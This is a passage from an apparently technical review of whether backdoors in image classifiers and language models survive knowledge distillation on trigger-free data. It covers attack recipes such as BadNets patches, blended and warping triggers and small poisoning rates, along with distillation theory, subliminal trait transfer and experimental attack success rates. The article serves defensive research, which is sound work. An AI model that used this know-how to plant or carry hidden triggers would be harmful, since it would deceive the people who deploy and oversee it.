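# Distilling a backdoored model into a new student on trigger-free data

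## Background: distilling a backdoored model and measuring what carries over

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Since 2020, researchers have tried using distillation to remove backdoors. They train a student on a suspect model's outputs for trigger-free inputs and then discard the suspect model, hoping the student will learn the task without the backdoor.

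The problem arises because many people build on models that someone else trained. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights, the numbers a network learns during training. People who download such weights usually cannot inspect the training data, and a backdoored model passes ordinary accuracy tests.

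### How an attacker trains a backdoor in

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built the earliest example on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. They copied a random share of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies the label they wanted the network to produce. Then they retrained the network on the original and altered images together. That corner is always dark in MNIST images, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor. They tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong label. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without the backdoor, which had 99.5% accuracy, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits did not get the attacker's label. In a second experiment, the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on a street sign. The backdoored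 network classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor.

The attack amounts to training on two goals at once. In the form that Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, give it, with a general trigger function B in place of simple addition, the attacker minimises the average of

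L(f(x), y) + L(f(B(x)), t)

over the training data. Here f is the model, x a clean input with correct label y, B(x) the same input with the trigger applied, and t the target label, the output that the attacker wants. L is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single correct label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. The left-hand term trains the task and the right-hand term trains the backdoor. Distillation on trigger-free inputs consults the teacher only where the left-hand term applied, and that is the whole intuition for why it might help.

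The formula weights the two goals equally, but attackers need far fewer triggered examples than clean ones. Hong and colleagues put triggers in 10% of their teachers' training images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues added about 50 images to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000, and their backdoor worked more than 90% of the time.

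A few triggers recur throughout the distillation experiments:

- The BadNets patch is a small fixed pattern, often 3×3 pixels, that the attacker pastes over a corner of the image.
- The Blended trigger of Chen and colleagues mixes a second picture, such as a cartoon or random noise, faintly into the whole image.
- SIG, from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, adds a faint sine wave of brightness: Δ sin(2πjf/m) at column j of an image m columns wide, where Δ sets the strength and f the number of waves.
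- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, adds nothing to the image and instead bends it slightly along a fixed warping field.
- The label-consistent attack of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, puts a corner pattern only on images that already belong to the target class, after distorting them so that their content is hard to recognise.
- The Trojan watermark comes from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. The attacker takes a finished network, picks a shape such as a logo, and adjusts the pixels inside it until a chosen internal neuron responds strongly. Retraining the later layers then ties that neuron to the target label.

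SIG and the label-consistent attack never use a false label, which makes the poisoned images harder to spot by eye but also makes the backdoor harder to plant. When Turner and colleagues put the corner pattern on correctly labelled images without changing them further, the attack mostly failed: even at 25% poisoning, only one class passed a 50% success rate. The network could recognise those images from their content without relying on the pattern, which is why the label-consistent attack also distorts them. Barni and colleagues made SIG work by marking a larger fraction of the target class, 30% in their opening MNIST example. In WaNet, the attacker also trains the network on correctly labelled images warped in random other ways, so that it responds to one particular warp and not to warping in general.

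### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier model compression work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They wanted to compress a large model, or a group of models, into one small enough to deploy, and did not consider security.

A classifier's final layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

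pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher sees a picture of a cat and produces logits of 6 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. At T = 1 the probabilities are 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At T = 4 the same logits give 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. The order is the same, but the two wrong answers now hold 37% of the probability instead of 2%, so ignoring the difference between dog and truck noticeably increases the student's loss. The full set of probabilities is called a soft label, while a hard label would be only "cat".

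The student sees the same picture and produces its own probabilities q at the same temperature. Training adjusts it to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the teacher's probabilities p:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy with the soft labels, which differs from the divergence only by a term that depends on the teacher alone, so both losses give the same gradient for the student's weights. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

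Where true labels are available, many studies add a second term:

α · T² · KL(p‖q) + (1 − α) · L(student at T = 1, y)

The mixing weight α sets the balance between the true labels and the teacher's soft labels. Gradients from the soft labels shrink as 1/T², so the factor T² keeps a change of temperature from also changing that balance. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the teacher.

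These settings vary between the backdoor studies. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a temperature of 4 and a weight of 0.7 on distillation. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses no labels. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) distills language models, using a temperature of 2 and a weight of 0.5, but its second loss term trains the student on text the teacher wrote, so both terms depend on the teacher's outputs. Whether a study uses true labels matters when comparing results, because true labels add information that the teacher did not supply and weaken the influence of whatever its outputs carry.

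Hinton and colleagues pointed out that the inputs for distillation could be entirely unlabelled. They also ran an experiment that is relevant to backdoors, although it wasn't designed to study them. They removed every 3 from the MNIST images on which the student learned to copy the teacher. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its mistakes occurred because its bias term for the class "3" was too low, and after the experimenters raised that term to suit the test set, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. So a student can learn how its teacher treats inputs that the student has never seen. However, threes share strokes with twos and eights, while a backdoor trigger such as a yellow square or a sine wave may not resemble anything in the clean data.

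In *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation* (2020), Yoshida and Fujino used distillation as a defence. They distilled a backdoored image classifier on clean, unlabelled data, reasoning that clean data does not activate the backdoor and so the student receives only the clean part of the teacher's knowledge. They reported that the student performed about as well as a model that never had a backdoor. Their companion paper, *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2020), also compared the teacher's and student's answers on the original training set to identify the images that the attacker had tampered with.

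### The inputs and the student

Later experiments differ mainly in two respects. One is the transfer data, the inputs on which the student copies the teacher. In the easiest case, these are real examples of the teacher's own task. Hong and colleagues, for instance, trained their teachers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and gave some of their students 10,000 clean images from the same set.

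Often the user has no such images, because the training data are private or the model's provider never released them. Distillation without them is called data-free distillation, although the student still needs inputs. These can be real images of other things, known as out-of-distribution data. Pang and colleagues used Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with teachers trained on other image sets, and Hong and colleagues used patches cut from a single large picture. The inputs can also be artificial. Lee and colleagues include synthetic images made with the graphics library OpenGL, independently of the teacher. Other methods train a generator to produce images on which teacher and student disagree, so the suspect model helps determine the student's inputs.

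All of these count as trigger-free as long as nobody added the attacker's trigger to them. A generated image, or even a natural one, can still contain something the teacher responds to much as it does to the trigger.

The other difference is the student's starting point. A fresh student begins from random weights chosen independently of the teacher, which is necessary when their architectures differ. Pang and colleagues instead start from a copy of the backdoored model and replace a random fraction of the weights in each layer with new random values, using a larger fraction in the deeper layers. This preserves some of the teacher's skill, and perhaps some of its backdoor. If such a student turns out clean, the result can't be attributed to distillation alone, because replacing the weights may have helped remove the backdoor. If the student is still backdoored, the backdoor may have come from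 the remaining original weights or from the teacher's outputs.

With language models, the teacher and student can also be trained separately from the same base model. Sumit and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Cloud and colleagues, note that the student can then pick up a teacher's trait even from outputs unrelated to that trait, which is called subliminal learning. Models in the same product family don't necessarily share a base. Sumit and colleagues distil a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters into one with 0.5 billion, and they count the two as having different bases.

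### Measuring what carries over

Nearly every study reports clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that a model classifies correctly. ASR is the share of triggered test inputs to which the model assigns the target label. A successful defense leaves the student with high clean accuracy and low ASR. Both metrics are necessary because a student that has learned nothing will often have a low ASR too.

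Turner and colleagues define ASR as a conditional probability:

ASR = Pr[ f(B(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

The condition excludes images that already belong to the target class. Not every paper states this exclusion, which affects how to read a small ASR. Suppose a task has ten equally common classes, and a student with no backdoor ignores the trigger. If the student classifies a share a of the images correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong answers, its ASR is (1 − a)/9. This is 2.8% for a student with 75% accuracy and 10% for one that guesses at random. If the tester includes target-class images, the ASR becomes 0.9 × (1 − a)/9 + 0.1 × a, which equals 10% at any accuracy. An ASR of 10% can therefore belong to a student that guesses at random or, if target-class images are included, to one with perfect accuracy. For ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes,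 the 10% figure drops to about 0.1%.

Real triggers also cause errors in clean models because they cover or distort part of the image, and these errors may be concentrated in one class. One of Hong and colleagues' students, distilled on clean CIFAR-10 images from a teacher with an 8×8 Trojan patch, had 72.6% clean accuracy and an ASR of 17.8%. If its errors were spread evenly across the other classes, the ASR would be about 3%. The excess could be a remnant of the backdoor, or an 8×8 patch could have the same effect on any mediocre classifier of 32×32 images. A control student, trained in the same way but from a clean teacher or without a teacher, would settle the question if tested on the same triggered images.

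Gu and colleagues ran a control of this kind in 2017. They retrained the later layers of their backdoored street-sign network to recognise Swedish signs, and its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, a drop of 13.3 points. When they did the same with a network that had no backdoor, accuracy dropped by 2.5 points, from 72.7% to 70.2%. So about a fifth of the backdoored network's drop would probably have happened without the backdoor.

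High scores need the same check. A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed change that makes a model misclassify many different inputs, even though nobody has tampered with the model. Gu and colleagues note that the same change can work across different network architectures. A trigger that pushes a student towards the target label in this way will score well even if no backdoor passed from the teacher. The Trojan triggers are especially suspect because the attacker designs them around neurons that a clean network already had. Yet the published tables rarely include controls. Lee and colleagues, for example, list the clean accuracy of unattacked models but leave their ASR blank.

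With language models, the control can be a different input as well as a different student. Sumit and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request containing the string "tq", then tested them with six other two-letter strings. Qwen teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of the request refused 99.5% of the time on "tq" and 99.0% of the time on the other strings. Their ASR was nearly perfect, but the rule they had learned was closer to "refuse after any odd ending". Sumit and colleagues therefore report selectivity, the refusal rate on the exact trigger minus the average rate on the control strings, which was 0.005 for these teachers.

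They also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher. The trigger appeared in 150 of the 3,000 prompts, and for these students they paired each of the 150 with the refusal. Llama and Gemma students learned the end-of-request backdoor from those examples alone and refused on the exact trigger 87% to 93% of the time, so the high ASR of their distilled counterparts is weak evidence that anything came from the teacher. Students can't learn the backdoor this way from trigger-free transfer data. But a rare string might still disrupt any small model's behavior, so the control strings are still necessary.

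## Theoretical arguments: what a student can learn about a trigger it never sees

A precise version of Yoshida and Fujino's argument for distilling on clean data is almost trivial to prove, but real distillation often breaks its conditions.

### Identical outputs give identical students

Let f* be the backdoored teacher and f a clean teacher. A distillation run depends on the student's starting weights, the transfer inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the teacher's outputs on those inputs, the true labels if the loss uses them, and random choices such as batch order. Suppose that f*(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) for every transfer input and that everything else is the same in both runs. Then both runs perform the same calculations and produce students with the same weights. If the starting weights and batch order are random but independent of the teacher, the two students have the same probability distribution.

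This holds for any architecture, loss and trigger. It implies that the student's ASR equals that of a control student distilled from the clean teacher. That ASR can still be high, because both students will respond to the trigger if it acts as a universal adversarial perturbation.

Some of the conditions are easy to overlook. The transfer inputs include every crop or blend that the training code makes before it queries the teacher. Some forms of distillation also train the student to match the teacher's internal activations, in which case those must be identical too. The inputs also must not depend on the teacher. This rules out generators that search for inputs on which the teacher and student disagree, because a different teacher would lead to different images.

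The argument still works if f* and f rarely disagree on transfer inputs. If they disagree on a random transfer input with probability ε, then n independent inputs contain no disagreement with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − nε. For 10,000 inputs and an ε of one in a million, this probability is at least 99%.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this observation as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker first picks a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no function f from some class. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from the distribution, and the attacker picks a second function f* from the same class that differs from f at x* but on at most a share ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

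The winning strategy is a kind of distillation. The defender trains many learners, each on about 1/(5ε) examples of the outputs of the given function f*, and takes a majority vote of their predictions on the input x*. Each learner has at least an 80% chance of seeing no example on which f* and f disagree. Its training data are then exactly what f would have produced, so it will tend to predict f(x*), and the mismatch with f*(x*) exposes the trigger. The best achievable confidence is the larger of 1/2 and 1 − cεd, where c is a constant and d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

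This guarantee is weak for neural networks. Their VC dimension is typically at least on the order of the number of weights, so for a network with 10 million weights the bound is informative only if f* and f disagree on far fewer than one input in 10 million. Christiano and colleagues also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can win the game for the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

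The assumption that the trigger is random matters even more, because real attackers choose their triggers. For example, if a corner pixel is always dark in clean images, an image where it is bright has probability zero under the clean distribution. A learner with low average error on clean inputs could give any answer on such an image. The identical-outputs argument still applies, so the student will match its control, but no theorem shows that the control answers correctly.

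### How the backdoor can still get through

A backdoor can still reach the student if the teacher's soft labels differ slightly on clean inputs, if the trigger condition occurs naturally in the transfer data, or if the student's starting weights are related to the teacher's.

Backdoor training changes weights that the clean task also uses, so a backdoored teacher and a clean one will rarely produce exactly the same soft labels, even when their top answers match. Hong and colleagues proposed this difference to explain why backdoors passed to students through out-of-distribution images. Because the teacher had played no part in producing those images, they inferred that its outputs were the likely source. They did not identify which part of the soft labels was responsible.

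A simplified student shows how much such differences could matter. Suppose the student has fixed internal features and learns only a final linear layer, with squared error as its loss, until training converges. Two students with the same start, one for each teacher, then differ on a triggered input x′ by

s*(x′) − s(x′) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x′) · [f*(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)]

The coefficients aᵢ depend on how the features of x′ relate to those of the transfer inputs, not on either teacher. If the features the trigger adds never vary in the transfer data, they contribute nothing to the coefficients. Otherwise, small differences between the teachers' outputs can accumulate. With 10,000 inputs, differences of 0.001 and coefficients of equal size a, the sum is 10a if all the terms share a sign, and around 0.1a if the signs are random. The average discrepancy on clean data is therefore a poor guide to the risk. Hard labels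 would remove the discrepancy if both teachers had the same top answer on every transfer input, because the students would then receive identical training data.

The support argument concerns whether the transfer inputs contain examples of the backdoor. Lee and colleagues describe a backdoor as a rule R, where R(x) = 1 means that x satisfies the condition for the target label. Let ρ be the probability that a random transfer input satisfies the rule, so that n inputs contain nρ examples on average. With an artificial trigger, only the attacker's transformation produces such inputs, so ρ is practically zero and the student never sees an example. If the attacker instead builds the rule on a pattern already present in ordinary images, ρ can be as large as 3%, and 10,000 clean images would then include about 300 examples.

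The relevant R is the rule the teacher learned, which may be broader than the one the attacker intended. Sumit and colleagues' Qwen teachers refused after almost any odd ending, so a dataset without "tq" could still have activated the backdoor many times. Lee and colleagues write that transfer succeeds only when the trigger occurs naturally in the student's data. That is too strong as a general claim, because it leaves out the effects of the soft labels on other inputs and of the starting weights.

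### A linear example

A model with three weights is enough to show the effect of the data and of the starting point. Let the teacher compute

f*(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 8x₃

and give the target label whenever the result is positive. The third input is the trigger, which is always 0 in clean data and 1 when the attacker applies it. On the clean input (−1, 1, 0) the teacher's score is −3. With the trigger it is 5, and the label flips.

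We now train a linear student with weights w on clean data, using half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for the third weight is the student's error multiplied by x₃, which is always 0 in clean data, so that weight never changes. A fresh student that starts with w₃ = 0.1 ends near (2, −1, 0.1) and scores the triggered input at −2.9, so the backdoor is gone. An exact copy of the teacher starts at (2, −1, 8). Its loss is already zero, so all its gradients are zero and its third weight stays at 8. Both students match the teacher on every clean input, so no test on clean data could tell them apart.

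A partly reset copy, like the ones Pang and colleagues use, keeps the backdoor unless the reset replaces the third weight, because further clean training alone doesn't change that weight. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls every weight towards zero, would eventually remove the 8, but at a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, the weight takes about 13,900 steps to halve.

Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved the general version for linear classifiers distilled on soft labels. When there are fewer training examples than input dimensions, a student that starts at zero converges to the projection of the teacher's weights onto the data span, the set of all linear combinations of the training inputs. The student therefore learns only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in this span. In the example above, the clean data span only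 the first two directions, so the student would end at (2, −1, 0).

However, the same theorem implies that a student can learn the teacher's response to the trigger even from data that varies only slightly in the trigger direction. If the inputs have a probability density, so that they vary in every direction, a student with at least as many examples as dimensions recovers the teacher's weights exactly. Three examples would be enough here, given unlimited training time.

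Training time turns out to matter a great deal. Suppose the third input is no longer fixed at 0 in the transfer data but varies independently of the others, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Because the other inputs are independent of it, they drop out of its expected gradient, which is the gap between the student's third weight and the teacher's multiplied by 0.1² = 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, the expected gap shrinks by 0.1% per step:

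expected w₃ after k steps = 8 − 7.9 × 0.999ᵏ

| Steps | Expected third weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 |
| 5,000 | 7.95 |

If the first two inputs are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the gaps in their weights shrink by 10% per step and are more than 99% closed after 50 steps. At that point the student has learned the task and hardly any of the backdoor. After 5,000 steps it has learned both, although no transfer input came close to the full trigger. If the third input had a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, its weight would still be only about 0.5 after 5,000 steps. So two experimenters with the same teacher and data could report opposite results because one trained for longer.

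The unused direction that protects the student also let the attacker plant the backdoor. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define the memorization capacity of a learning problem as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a model could attach arbitrary labels while still classifying the real data correctly. They prove that a poisoning attack of the kind they study can succeed only if this capacity is above zero for the sets of inputs that the attacker's available triggers can create. For linear classifiers on data that fill s of d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s, which is 1 in the example above. With enough unused dimensions, a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the data look like.

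For linear classifiers whose data fill the whole space, the capacity is zero, so an attacker has to accept some damage on clean inputs. In the example with a varying third input, the weight of 8 adds fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.8 to the teacher's clean scores. More flexible models can avoid this trade-off. Manoj and Blum give the example of functions on an interval that may change sign a limited number of times. Even if the data cover the interval uniformly, such a function can flip its answer at isolated points that have probability zero. A student sampling that interval would almost surely never draw those points.

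### Shared starting weights

The exact copy in the linear example started with the backdoor and never lost it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) studies a less obvious case. The teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, the teacher acquires a trait, and the student then imitates the teacher on inputs that may be unrelated to the trait. The paper's theorem concerns a single small step of this imitation.

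Let L_T be the loss on which the teacher trained and g its gradient at θ₀. After one small step of size ε, the teacher's weights are

θ_T = θ₀ − εg

The student will imitate the teacher on some set of inputs. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on those inputs with respect to its weights, taken at θ₀. To first order, the teacher's step changed these outputs by −εJg. If the student's loss is half the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its gradient at θ₀ is εJᵀJg, and a student step of size α gives

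θ_S = θ₀ − αεJᵀJg

The effect on the teacher's own training loss, evaluated at the student's new weights, is then

L_T(θ_S) − L_T(θ₀) ≈ gᵀ(θ_S − θ₀) = −αε‖Jg‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so to first order the student's step never raises the teacher's loss, whatever the inputs. The step lowers that loss unless Jg = 0, which would mean the teacher's step had no first-order effect on the outputs the student copies. A Kullback-Leibler loss inserts another matrix between Jᵀ and J but leaves the sign unchanged.

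This proof requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. If their starting weights are unrelated, the gap between them is mostly that arbitrary initial difference. The student's gradient then reflects this difference as well as what the teacher learned, so the square in the proof no longer appears.

For a backdoored teacher, L_T is the sum of a clean term and a backdoor term, so g = g_c + g_b. The theorem guarantees that the sum does not rise. The backdoor term on its own changes by

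−αε (Jg_b)ᵀ(Jg_c + Jg_b)

which can have either sign. Suppose Jg_c = (3, 0) and Jg_b = (−1, 0.5). Then the clean loss falls by 6αε, the backdoor loss rises by 1.75αε, and the total falls by 4.25αε, as the theorem requires. Here the student moves towards the teacher and away from the backdoor in the same step. The theorem alone therefore does not prove that a backdoor transfers.

This argument is more informative when the shared starting point already does the clean task well, for example when the attacker fine-tunes a public base model. The clean gradient g_c is then close to zero at the start, and the change in the backdoor loss is approximately −αε‖Jg_b‖², which can't be positive. But a lower backdoor loss doesn't necessarily mean that the backdoor works. If the target label's probability on triggered inputs rises from 0.1% to 1%, the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6, and the ASR may still be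 zero.

Jg_b can also be zero. In the linear model, clean inputs have x₃ = 0, so the outputs that the student copies do not depend on the third weight. A student that shares the teacher's original starting weights keeps w₃ = 0.1, as a fresh student does. Shared starting weights help the backdoor transfer only where the same weights affect both the triggered behavior and the outputs on transfer data. Such overlap is common in deep networks, but its extent varies.

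Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, propose a measure of this overlap. They take the weight shift between a clean teacher and its poisoned counterpart and calculate how much of it one could reconstruct, to first order, from the outputs the student matches. Their susceptibility χ is the share of the shift's effect on the hidden behavior that this reconstruction preserves. It is 0 for the linear example. In their experiments, the teacher learned to swap the labels of trousers and sandals, while the student copied only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. They found χ near 0 for small convolutional networks, about 0.11 for a narrow fully connected network and about 0.73 for a simulated quantum network, and transfer increased in the same order. The hidden behavior involved no trigger, but the calculation would apply equally to behavior that did.

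### From one step to a full training run

The proof covers only the first step of distillation, and real distillation takes thousands. After that step, the student is no longer at θ₀ and its derivatives have changed. The teacher has also moved a long way from its starting weights, and Zhang and Chen argue that the linear approximation fails if the teacher moves too far. Many different weight changes can then produce similar outputs on the transfer data, and the student may learn one that doesn't produce the hidden behavior.

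Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured whether the alignment lasts. Their teacher learned to classify MNIST digits through ten outputs, and the student learned to match only three additional outputs, which had no training target, on random noise. At each step they compared the student's imitation gradient with the gradient that would improve its digit classification. Over 100 runs, the two gradients had a positive inner product on about 78% of steps, but they were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. This weak alignment was still responsible for the transfer. Removing the aligned component from each update lowered average digit accuracy from 55% to 10%, about the level of guessing, while the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before.

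In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the same kind of setup. They track how an imitation step changes the student's prediction on one example x from the teacher's training set, and split the change into three parts. The first comes from the teacher's training steps on x itself, and it always pushes the student towards the label the teacher learned for x. The second comes from the drift of the network's derivatives during training, and the third from the teacher's steps on all other examples. Li and colleagues argue that the second and third parts behave like zero-mean noise, so they cancel over many steps while the first accumulates.

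The cancellation is an assumption, and it may not hold for a backdoor. Suppose x is a stop sign with a yellow square, which the teacher learned to label as a speed-limit sign. The other training examples include many stop signs without the square, which the teacher learned to label correctly. They share most of their features with x, so their influence on x would tend to favor the correct label consistently. Whether the backdoor's effect on x survives this would depend on how strongly the network separates the trigger from the rest of the image, which the decomposition alone doesn't determine.

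The theorem's derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most of these experiments use Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately. After rescaling, the change in the teacher's loss is no longer minus a square, so it could in principle be positive. Yet *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters picked up traits under Adam but not under plain gradient descent, even at similarly low training loss. They also did not pick up traits when training updated all the weights instead of a small low-rank addition to them.

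*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer with plain gradient descent and full fine-tuning, in a 160-million-parameter model and at a much higher learning rate than Adam needed. The two results are compatible with each other and with the theorem, which gives the direction of a very small step but no minimum size for its effect.

Tang and colleagues also found transfer between language models with different starting weights, so a shared start is sufficient for the one-step result but not necessary for subliminal learning. Unrelated starting weights remove one route for the backdoor, but the identical-outputs argument for safety also requires teachers with and without a trait to give the same outputs, and their soft labels differ.

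### Log-linearity in language models

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a mechanism that does not rely on shared starting weights. They consider the probability that a language model gives response r to prompt p under a system prompt s, a standing instruction such as "always answer in Spanish". Their hypothesis is that the logarithm of this probability is approximately an inner product of two vectors:

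log Pr[r | p, s] ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

One vector depends only on the instruction and the other only on the prompt and response. The suggested number of dimensions is about 10,000, far smaller than the number of possible texts.

The theory needs further assumptions before it can predict the effects of training. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), lecture notes from a talk by one of the paper's authors, sets them out. Fine-tuning must leave the ψ vectors almost unchanged and mainly shift φ(∅), the vector for an empty system prompt. The ψ vectors must also be roughly the same across models, because otherwise there would be no reason for an effect to carry over from one model to another.

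Under these assumptions, an example (p, r) pushes a model towards the behavior described by s if

log Pr[r | p, s] − log Pr[r | p] ≈ ⟨φ(s) − φ(∅), ψ(p, r)⟩ > 0

Most examples are unrelated to the behavior and score slightly above or below zero by chance. When a student trains on many examples that score slightly above zero, their small effects add up. Aden-Ali and colleagues scored a dataset of preferred and rejected responses in this way and kept the top fraction. A student trained on the selected examples answered in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. The method also worked across model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) separately applied the method to select 25,000 pairs from 740,000, and found that the student showed more flattery or misalignment than one trained on a random subset.

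In these experiments the teacher influenced the student only by selecting the training data, not by writing the responses. This selection violates the condition that the transfer data must not depend on the teacher. A user who lets a suspect model filter a clean dataset therefore loses the protection of the identical-outputs argument, even if the student later trains only on human-written text.

The theory's prediction for an ordinary backdoor is less clear. We can treat the backdoor as an instruction to refuse any request that contains "tq". On a request without "tq", this instruction should barely change the probability of any response, so the scores are close to zero and add up to little. A preference for Spanish, by contrast, can affect the model's choices on almost every prompt.

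If log-linearity held exactly, though, it would also lead back to Phuong and Lampert's result. If the ψ vectors of the trigger-free examples span all 10,000 dimensions, a student that matches the teacher's log-probabilities on all of them has the same φ(∅) as the teacher, and so responds to triggered requests in the same way. For the same reason, a backdoored and a clean teacher could not agree on all those examples and still differ on the trigger. A backdoor could leave behavior on clean text unchanged only if it used a direction that clean text never uses, like the third weight in the linear example, or if it belonged to the part of the model's behavior that the approximation misses. The published evidence for log-linearity doesn't show which of these applies to real backdoors.

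The theory also does not extend to a student that starts from random weights. Syla and Li report that Golowich, Liu and Shetty earlier measured the low-dimensional structure and found that it is absent in a randomly initialized language model and emerges during pretraining. Such a student therefore does not yet have the ψ vectors the mechanism depends on.

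## Experiments with real, trigger-free images

Some of the clearest results come from Lee and colleagues, who trained ImageNet classifiers with four well-known backdoors and distilled each into a smaller network on clean ImageNet photographs. The triggers are the BadNets patch, the Blended picture, the WaNet warp and Refool, which adds a faint reflection like one in a photograph taken through a window. The networks are ResNets, a standard design for image recognition, and the number in each name is its number of layers. The table lists attack success rates.

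| Trigger | ResNet50 teacher | ResNet18 student | ResNet18 teacher | Half-width ResNet18 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.11% | 0.11% | 99.00% | 0.12% |
| Blended | 99.89% | 0.10% | 99.64% | 0.12% |
| WaNet | 99.98% | 0.09% | 98.25% | 0.58% |
| Refool | 97.73% | 0.80% | 96.37% | 0.98% |

With a thousand classes, a student that ignores the trigger scores about 0.1% if the test includes target-class images, so BadNets and Blended are at chance in both students. Refool scores eight to ten times higher, and WaNet scores about six times higher in the half-width student. Without a control student, it's hard to tell how much of the excess comes from the backdoor and how much comes from the reflection or warp simply damaging the image.

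Lee and colleagues ran these tests as a baseline for a new attack that does survive distillation, so they had a reason to want the ordinary backdoors to fail. That motive is unlikely to explain much of a drop from 99% to 0.1%. The ResNet18 students were also about as accurate as the student of an unattacked teacher, classifying 70.4% to 71.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 70.5%.

However, these students also learned from the true labels, which had a weight of 0.3 in the loss. When Lee and colleagues lowered the teacher's weight from 0.7 to 0.5 for one version of their own attack, the student's ASR fell from 95% to 53%. The ordinary backdoors might therefore have transferred more strongly to a student trained without true labels.

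Someone who has all of ImageNet with its labels has little need for the suspect model. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on the true labels without a teacher, and it reached 69.8%, about a point below the distilled students.

They also examined why the ordinary backdoors disappeared. For each teacher, they found the four internal channels that contributed most to the target label's score on triggered images, then ranked them against the other channels by how much they contributed on 20,000 random clean images. The BadNets and Blended channels came out around the 20th percentile, the Refool channels around the 10th and the WaNet channels below the 1st. Clean images therefore gave the student little information about these channels, much as the clean data in the linear example never varied the third input. The separation is only partial, though, because a channel at the 20th percentile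 still contributes something on clean images.

Repairing the teacher directly was much less reliable. After fine-tuning on 1% of the clean training data, the ResNet50 with the Blended trigger still had an ASR of 99.9%. Fine-tuning reduced the BadNets ASR to 0.7%, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 52.5%. A method that merges the backdoored network with a pruned copy left the ASR above 90% for all four backdoors. The comparison favors distillation because it used far more clean data, but a student with new weights also has no old backdoor to unlearn.

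### Fresh students on 10,000 images

Hong and colleagues tested more triggers with much less data. They distilled ten backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers into fresh networks less than a third of the teachers' size. Each student trained to convergence on 10,000 clean images, a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, over 170 epochs (passes through the data). Their stated objective contains only the divergence between the student's outputs and the teacher's.

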